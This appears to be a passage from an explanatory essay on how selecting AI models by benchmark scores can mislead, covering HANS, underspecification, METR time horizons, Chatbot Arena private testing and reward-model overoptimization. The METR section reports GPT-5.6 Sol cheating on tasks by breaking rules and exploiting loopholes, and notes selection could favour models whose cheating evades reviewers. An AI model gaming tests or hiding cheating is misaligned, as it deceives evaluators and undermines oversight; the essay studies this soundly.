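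On 9,815 new pairs from the same collection, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. There were 6,526 pairs that every model got right and 526 that every model got wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the models a second test, called HANS. In its hardest part, the second sentence of each pair reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. Guessing would give 50%, because the test counts "contradicts" and "neither" as the same answer. The table lists the 100 models' accuracy on five kinds of pairs.

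| First sentence | False conclusion | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
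| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

### Why the score did not favour word order

A model can do well on MNLI by answering "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) note in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that this shortcut is often right in the MNLI training set and almost never wrong. They suspect that the people who wrote the pairs reused words to save effort. Respecting word order therefore adds almost nothing to a model's score. In the Price equation, the covariance between respect for word order and the score is close to zero, so selecting by score has little effect on the trait, and other influences determine it.

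The same holds for a developer who picks the best of the finished models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports on 100 fine-tuning runs of a larger version of BERT. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was only 0.07, with a margin of error that included zero. If the true correlation were 0.07, picking the model with the best MNLI score out of 100 (a selection intensity of 2.51) would raise the HANS score by 0.18 standard deviations. That is 3 points for the swapped sentences in the first row of the table, where the standard deviation was 17 points.

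Small differences in the main score may also be mostly luck. In the 2023 study *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT on a different language task had test scores with a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the real differences between runs was only 0.21, which gives a reliability of about 0.07. The runs in the top 15% on one set of questions were 0.09 points better than average on another.

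More training on the same score probably wouldn't make McCoy's models all treat word order the same way. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models. That work found that the models that used word order and the models that ignored it lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of weights with low error, surrounded by weights with higher error. A model would have to get worse at the task before it could move from one basin to the other in small steps.

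### Unselected traits that come out the same every time

A trait that the score ignores doesn't have to vary at random. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemics. Early in an outbreak, case numbers determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day with β = 0.4 and D = 5, and also with β = 0.3 and D = 10. Both settings fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model 15% of people are infected at the peak with the first and 30% with the second.

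When a program fits β and D in small steps from a starting guess, its forecast depends on that guess. The forecasts scatter if each run draws its guess at random, but they all agree if every run starts from the same guess, even though the data don't support that forecast over the others. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that the score selected for what they have in common.

The last row of McCoy's table may be a case of this. No model got more than 4% of the passive sentences right. Both sentences in each of these pairs have the two nouns in the same order, so a model that had learned to compare noun order, but not to notice the passive, would still answer incorrectly. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's original training taught it little about passives that fine-tuning could use. The experiment can't separate this explanation from a preference built into the fine-tuning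 method, because all 100 runs shared the starting model and the method. In the Price equation, a built-in preference appears as a covariance with w (the actual change in probability) that doesn't come from the reward.

D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times, so they could examine the effect of the starting model separately. One test measured how strongly each fine-tuned model linked gendered pronouns to occupations, and they correlated this with the real share of women in each occupation. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models fine-tuned from the same copy tended to have similar values. Accuracy on the main task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%.

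### Underspecification in vision and medicine

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the kind used in training. They distinguish this from a score that rewards the wrong trait, as when a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Ink did predict the diagnosis in the training photographs, so retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault. When training is underspecified, a good model may be among the possible results, but no one can pick it out by its score.

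Researchers tested for underspecification by retraining models with different random seeds and comparing how much their scores varied on the ordinary test and on a stress test, which probes a specific requirement. Fifty ResNet-50 models, a common type of image classifier, averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

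The medical example was a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the ordinary test. Smaller tests produce more scatter, but the difference remained in a statistical comparison that accounted for this (z = 2.47, p = 0.007).

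The problem also affects DNA-based predictions like those cattle breeders use. Neighbouring markers carry nearly the same information, so a program can choose any one of them to represent the group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed in these choices. The predictors did about equally well on British patients, but their ranking on those patients correlated only weakly (0.135) with their ranking on patients from other backgrounds.

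This method finds only traits that vary between seeds. It would have missed the passive sentences, on which all of McCoy's models failed together.

### Whether larger models vary less

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that random seeds make little difference to the ordinary test results of larger language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). Training followed much the same course in all but a few runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assign to the next word. Late in training, these probabilities became more alike again in larger models, but never in smaller ones. Agreement was weakest for rare words and for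 content words, such as nouns.

The evidence for larger models comes from very few runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), an extra training stage had an effect in the same direction in every category of downstream task for all three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports scores on standard tests from three fine-tuning runs. For one method, the standard deviations were 0.35 to 0.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.31 to 0.6 at 14 billion. Seeds can still matter more than the usual error bars imply. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that developers usually quote.

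For traits outside the ordinary tests, making models larger has not reliably narrowed the spread. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found examples in both directions. They reset the last layers of two Qwen models 80 times each, and each time retrained the model on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one of which mostly failed to give a valid answer. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at or above chance.

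The second experiment used much smaller models that learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. The test used new sentences on which the two rules gave different answers, so a model that always followed the correct rule would score 100% and one that always followed the simpler rule would score 0%. Models with three layers clustered around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100% but some scored 0%, so they differed more from each other even though each was more consistent.

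Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of cities. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles, using cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The models' errors after the first stage were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on angles involving cities from both groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Choosing models by their first-stage error hardly helped. Of the 27 models with the lowest error, two reached 30% accuracy on these mixed angles, and a random 27 would contain one or two.

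Yang and Park also fine-tuned public models of two sizes, using ten random seeds for each, and asked questions that required combining two separately learned facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. The spread grew along with the average, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Yang and Park say the effect at larger scale is unknown.

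Safety traits can vary in the same way. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning of a Llama model with about a billion parameters could give a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. None of these studies repeated the full training of a frontier model, so they don't show how much such traits vary at that scale.

### Adding the missing test to the score

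A developer who knows about the word-order problem can test all 100 finished models on it and keep the best. With McCoy's models, the developer would get one that scores 66% on swapped sentences but at most 4% on passives, because no model scored higher on passives.

Training on new examples can have a larger effect. Min and colleagues took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and added the resulting pairs to the training set, labeled to show that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Adding 405 such pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, raised average accuracy on swapped sentences in HANS from 19% to 100%. The MNLI score stayed at 84%.

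Accuracy also improved on some related constructions. With 1,215 added pairs, it rose from 41% to 89% on sentences like the one about the judge behind the manager, and from 33% to 83% on those with a relative clause. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had some knowledge of grammar and needed only a few examples to start using it. But accuracy on passives reached only 13%. It also stayed low, rising from 12% to 23%, on pairs where the false conclusion is an unbroken piece of the first sentence, such as "The managers near the scientist shouted" and "The scientist shouted".

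The added examples also made the models less accurate on some sentence pairs. The original models almost always recognized that "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors". After the extra training, accuracy on such pairs fell to 67%, perhaps because the models had learned to treat swapped nouns as evidence that one sentence doesn't imply the other. The MNLI score didn't reflect this loss either.

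Adding HANS to the score would do little to help models meet other requirements. D'Amour and colleagues compared HANS with 11 other stress tests of the same language task and found correlations between −0.1 and 0.2. If a test has a correlation of 0.1 with HANS, picking the best of 100 models on HANS would raise the score on that test by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Selecting on more tests at once produces a smaller gain on each. If a developer ranks models by the plain average of k unrelated tests with equal spreads, each test has a correlation of 1/√k with the average, so the expected gain on each test is the selection intensity divided by √k. With 100 models, that gain is 2.51 standard deviations for a single test but 0.50 for each of 25 tests.

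Training on examples of each requirement doesn't have this particular limit, and it doesn't necessarily lower the ordinary score. D'Amour and colleagues report a preliminary result with a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. The model did just as well on the ordinary test after they removed the time stamps, which reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's health. But developers have to identify a requirement before they can write examples or remove data for it.

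Yang and Park instead trained a poor model to match a good model's internal signals on ordinary text, and kept this up during fine-tuning on the angle task. Accuracy on the mixed angles rose to about 28%. When they trained it to match only the good model's outputs, accuracy stayed at 7%. The matching needed no examples of the mixed angles, but Yang and Park had used the models' results on those angles to choose which one to copy.

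## Long-task ability and leaderboard rank

McCoy's models differed in a trait that their score didn't measure. Developers can also misjudge a trait that they do score, if measuring it is expensive or noisy. One example is the ability to finish long pieces of work without help. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, expresses this ability as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, since the model is usually several times faster than a person.

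METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task and marks every run as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to the formula

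odds of success = (H/t)ᵇ

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they equal 1 when t = H. With H = 16 hours and b = 1, a model has odds of 4 to 1 on four-hour tasks (an 80% chance of success) and 1 to 2 on 32-hour tasks (a 33% chance). Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, roughly fits these values. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours.

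### Too few long tasks

To estimate H, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it hard to set an upper limit on its ability. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

Running each of the five long tasks six times gives little more information than five yes-or-no answers, because repeated runs of the same task often have the same result. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a model has an even chance on each of the five tasks, it will solve between one and four of them 94% of the time. One success in five suggests odds of 1 to 4, and four in five suggests odds of 4 to 1, so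 with b = 1 these tasks alone would leave a sixteenfold range for H. The shorter tasks narrow the range, but METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview still ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that its current suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

Long tasks are scarce partly because human times are expensive to collect. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR assumed a wage of $150 an hour in another study. At that rate, one attempt at a 16-hour task would cost $2,400, and three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $216,000. When METR (2026) released the current version of the suite in January, only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. Still, the larger suite lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

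Errors in the human completion times affect every model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for error in those times, and the uncertainty intervals became 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is probably longer than the successful times imply. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the trend changed by less than 10% in every version, but none tested for the bias that would arise if METR hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which it may have done.

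A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of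 the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to research work, but a program can't score them, so an expert has to spend time judging each result.

### Three time horizons for one model

The scoring rule can matter more than the number of tasks, as in the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, the program that lets a model use tools. Cheating means breaking the task's rules or exploiting a loophole. METR uses language models and keywords to search the runs for cheating, and human reviewers then check the flagged runs.

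R&D World lists METR's results under three rules for scoring runs in which the model cheated. METR's standard rule counts these runs as failures and gives a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three results robust.

The standard rule can understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The second rule gives credit for work the model didn't do. The third avoids both problems, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that it throws away data from some of the most informative tasks. A developer who selected models by this test would also favour models that cheat well if cheating counted as success, and models that are honest or whose cheating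 reviewers don't find if it counted as failure.

### Choosing between two models

Suppose a developer is choosing between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview and wants the model with the longer horizon. Lee estimates 12 hours for Opus, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Horizons can double many times, so they are easier to compare in doublings. If we take 16 hours as the estimate for Mythos, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, it is 0.42 doublings above the estimate for Opus.

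A standard error is the standard deviation of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard errors. The standard errors are therefore about 0.95 doublings for Opus and 0.69 for Mythos. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.95² + 0.69²), or 1.17 doublings. The estimated difference is only about a third of that, which gives Mythos roughly a 64% chance of being the better model on this measure.

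This calculation underestimates the chance, because both models attempted the same tasks. A task with a wrong human time, or one that is unusually hard for AI, pushes both estimates in the same direction. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.57 doublings and the chance rises to about 76%. Comparing the models task by task is better than checking whether their intervals overlap, because it removes much of the shared error.

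The reliability of the test also depends on which models the developer compares. Suppose the standard error is 0.7 doublings, so the variance due to chance is 0.49. Among models released over several years, the true horizons might have a standard deviation of 3 doublings and a variance of 9. Reliability is then 9/9.49, or 0.95. Among twenty variants of one model, the standard deviation might be only 0.3 doublings and the variance 0.09, which gives a reliability of 0.09/0.58, or 0.16. The developer could therefore use the test to establish a trend over several years, but it would be nearly useless for choosing the best of the twenty variants.

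### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Public leaderboards use volunteers to reduce the cost of measurement. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, shows users two anonymous answers to their own prompt and asks which is better. A statistical model converts the results of these "battles" into a score for each AI, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, an AI with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of their battles.

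In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the results they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points.

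Private variants also collect prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. They also trained models with different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data therefore help on prompts like the Arena's, but it does not follow that a model with a higher Arena score is better at other work.

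Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the Arena. They recommended that the Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, publicly rejected the criticism. It said that it published scores only for models that providers had released, and that one provider's decision to test more variants was not unfair to the others. It also objected that the simulation treated all the variants as having the same true quality. Singh and colleagues had already questioned the first point, because nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public.

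### Why the winner's score is too high

The dispute over the simulation depends on how much of the spread in scores is real. By the breeder's equation, the winner's expected true lead is its apparent lead multiplied by reliability. The rest is overstatement:

overstatement = (1 − reliability) × selection intensity × standard deviation of the scores

The selection intensity for the best of 27 variants is 2.0. The table gives the expected results in leaderboard points, assuming the chance error has a standard deviation of 10 points.

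| Standard deviation of true quality | Reliability | Apparent lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

In the first row, a company submits the same model 27 times and gains 20 points from luck. In the last row, most of the lead is real, and users get a better model because the company tried many versions. Singh and colleagues' figure of 50 points for 20 variants corresponds to a standard deviation of about 27 points between scores, but we can't tell from it how much of that spread is luck.

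If the Arena scored the released model only on votes cast after it was chosen, the overstatement would disappear on average. If it pooled 3,000 earlier votes with 9,000 new ones, a quarter of the overstatement would remain. LMArena's position is therefore stronger for models that have been public for months than for newly listed ones. If LMArena also published all 27 scores, readers could estimate their spread and correct the winner's score.

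A company that can choose from 27 variants has a real advantage over a competitor that can afford only one, and new votes would not remove it. Votes also measure only what Arena users prefer, so a company that wants a model for long software tasks would be using the Arena score as a proxy for ability at those tasks.

### When a cheap indicator beats the costly test

An indicator trait is easy to measure and helps select for a trait that is harder to measure. Cattle breeders used a cow's productive life to select for fertility before they scored fertility directly. For AI models, Naam describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score from the research group Epoch AI. Among the models METR had tested, five more points on the index went with about one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

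To decide whether to use an indicator, a developer can compare the expected gains in the wanted trait, in standard deviations:

gain from the direct test = intensity × accuracy

gain from the indicator = intensity × accuracy × correlation with the wanted trait

The accuracy in the second line is how well the indicator test measures the indicator, and the correlation is between the true values of the two traits.

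Suppose a developer can afford a costly test on four variants, with an accuracy of 0.8. The expected intensity for the best of four is 1.03, so the gain is 1.03 × 0.8, or 0.82 standard deviations. For the same money, a cheap test with an accuracy of 0.9 can cover 100 variants, which raises the intensity to 2.51. If the indicator it measures has a correlation of 0.4 with the wanted trait, the gain is 2.51 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.90, and the cheap test is better. The costly test is better if the correlation is below 0.82/(2.51 × 0.9), or about 0.36.

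The cheap test yields a larger gain only because it is applied to more variants. With only four variants, its gain would be 1.03 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.37, less than half the gain from the costly test. A developer who has saved 100 checkpoints from one training run can use the cheap test at little extra cost. If each variant needs its own training run, the comparison should include the cost of those runs.

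Using both tests works better than using either alone. The developer can run the cheap test on all 100 variants and the costly one on the best four. Those four have an average intensity of 2.10, so with a correlation of 0.4 the first step yields 2.10 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.76 standard deviations. The second step yields slightly less than the 0.82 it would with four random variants, because the finalists differ less from each other. The total is about 1.5, and still about 1.35 if the correlation is 0.3. This plan costs twice as much as either test alone if their budgets are equal, but doubling the costly test to cover eight variants would raise its gain only to 1.14.

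An indicator can be useful for selection even if it predicts the wrong level. Naam compares horizons predicted from the Epoch index with records of real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. The 80% horizon on those tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. The predictions were 33 and 41 times too high, respectively. That is a serious error in a forecast of what AI can do, but if the index overstated every model's horizon 33-fold, it would still put the models in the right order. Its usefulness for selection depends on whether models with higher index scores also do better real work.

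The answer may depend on the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports figures from OpenAI's own research, in which the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so two models' success rates on this work may not be comparable. METR acknowledges a similar gap between its tests and ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic scoring. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small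 and biased, that we can learn almost nothing from the horizon about the automation of jobs. A developer who wants a model for everyday research should therefore treat even the expensive test as an indicator, and multiply its accuracy by its correlation with that work.

### What it costs to measure the correlation

To estimate the correlation, a developer has to run both tests on the same variants. Chance errors in either test weaken the observed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.4 and the tests' accuracies are 0.9 and 0.8, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.29. Dividing the observed correlation by both accuracies recovers the true one if the two tests' errors are unrelated. If some variants cheat in the same way on both tests, the estimate will be too high.

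A small sample makes the estimate almost useless. With 20 variants and an observed correlation of 0.29, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.90, even if both accuracies are known exactly. With the same observed correlation, the interval excludes zero only with nearly 50 variants. Narrowing it to 0.1 on either side of the estimate takes more than 600 variants, and it would still be too wide to distinguish 0.40 from the break-even value of 0.36.

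The Decoder reports that in METR's study of how well AI agents can speed up the training of a small language model, each agent could spend up to $10,000 per run. At that price, one run on each of four variants costs $40,000, and measuring the correlation costs $500,000 with 50 variants and $6 million with 600. The tests were also noisy. Two of the six models appeared to make progress, but METR checked and found that their gains were due to chance.

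A developer who is choosing a model only once would do better to spend the money on testing more variants directly. Measuring the correlation is worthwhile if the developer can reuse the result for many choices, as cattle breeders do with a reference population.

Results for public models tend to exaggerate the correlation, although using them saves the cost of running new tests. Newer and larger models usually do better on almost every test, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate when the sample includes both old and new models. Suppose that general progress contributes a standard deviation of 3 to each trait, and that the remaining differences have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. The correlation across all models is then (9 + 0.3)/(9 + 1), or 0.93. Among variants from the same stage of progress it is only 0.3, which is below the break-even value in the example.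 Among the BERT runs, the link between the ordinary test and the test of word order was weaker still.

The developer therefore has to measure the correlation among variants similar to those it will choose from, and measure it again when the training method changes. A random sample is best, because high scorers alone cover a narrow range and make the correlation look weaker. The developer should also reserve some of the budget to run the costly test on the variants the cheap test selects, since strong selection can weaken a proxy's link to the desired trait.

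## Choosing answers with a reward model

A reward model estimates how people would judge an answer, at a lower cost than asking them. It can score thousands of answers to the same prompt, so developers can select far more strictly with it than with human judges. Selecting too strictly leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

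### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

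A language model then wrote answers, and the researchers selected among them by proxy score, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They also scored the answers with the gold model. As selection became stronger, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

They measured the strength of selection by KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which expresses how far the new mix of answers is from the old one. In the notation of the Price equation, where selection changes an answer's share from qᵢ to qᵢ′ and wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ, it is

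KL = Σqᵢ′ log wᵢ

with natural logarithms. If nothing changes, every w is 1 and the divergence is zero. When the share of hint-following answers rose from 40% to 60% in the earlier example, the divergence was 0.6 × log 1.5 + 0.4 × log(2/3), or 0.08. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

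Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the divergence and fitted two curves to the gain in gold score, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. A higher α makes the initial gain faster, and a higher β makes it erode sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

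Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gain is 0.90 for the best of 10 and 1.25 for the best of 1,000. It peaks near n = 1,400 and falls to 1.16 by n = 60,000. Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and going well past the peak reduces it only slightly. With a less accurate proxy, β would be higher, and the gain would peak earlier and fall more steeply.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different curves, not by deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted new results up to n = 60,000.

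Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less under strong selection. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning diverged much more than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so equal divergence doesn't mean equally strong selection in the two methods.

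Developers can also train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization.

Chance error alone can't explain the fall. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus an unrelated error, and the gold score and error both followed bell curves, the breeder's equation would apply. The gain in gold score would be smaller than the gain in proxy score, but it would never become a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra words no longer help.

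### How many comparisons strong selection needs

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. In this model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and may move the language model by a divergence of at most K. The average gain in true reward over the original model is then at most

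σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. Whichever limit is lower determines the bound, so a developer with few comparisons gains nothing in this model from a larger K.

The proof of the data limit starts by counting answers. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which an average of 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. Z is the amount by which the best covered answer beats the average, or zero if none does. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of Z.

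For any positive number t, the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). This holds because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum, and because e^(t²σ²/2) is the average of e^(tX) when X follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, and its minimum is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The proof of the divergence limit ends with the same step. A standard inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K).

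The divergence limit is close to what a perfect judge would achieve. For the best of 1,000 answers, K is 5.9 and the limit is 3.44σ, while a perfect judge would achieve 3.24σ, since the selection intensity is 3.24.

Suppose that p is 0.01 and that K is large enough not to matter. With 300,000 comparisons, 2pM is 6,000 and the bound is σ√(2 log 6,001), or about 4.17σ. Doubling the comparisons to 600,000 raises the bound only to 4.33σ. Raising it by σ, to 5.17σ, would take about 32 million comparisons, more than 100 times the original number.

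Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the bound, and that this factor approaches √2 as the relevant quantities grow. At practical sizes the gap can be much wider. Their construction compares every pair among √(2M) answers. With 300,000 comparisons, there are 774 answers, and only about eight of them suit a given prompt when p is 0.01. Picking the best of these eight gains about 1.4σ, a third of the bound.

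### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, sampled 600 answers to each and had the gold model compare them in 300 separate pairs per prompt. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. To test each proxy, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They then selected the best of n answers by proxy score for many values of n and recorded the highest average gold score across those values.

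If the data limit has the right form, this peak should be linear in √log M. For the smallest proxy, a line in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation across ten values of M, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The returns to more data therefore diminish much faster than a square-root law implies.

A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%. Between M = 600 and M = 300,000, log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range √log M is nearly linear in log M. Paired tests found no significant difference between the two fits for the smallest proxy, but √log M fit significantly better for the two larger proxies trained on noiseless labels.

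The pattern held when the researchers added random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fits were slightly worse. It also held when, instead of using best-of-n, they reweighted the 8,192 answers to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning. They did not train a language model on the rewards, so the formula remains untested for actual reinforcement learning.

The experiment supports the shape of the formula more than the explanation behind it. In the theory, comparisons contain no information about answers outside the data set. But the test used new prompts and answers, so the proxies could succeed only by generalizing from features of the answers they had seen. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough measure of this generalization, but they didn't measure it, and each fitted line had two free constants. Gold scores also departed from a bell curve on all four prompts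 they examined. A developer can expect diminishing returns from more comparisons, but can't calculate a safe n from the bound.
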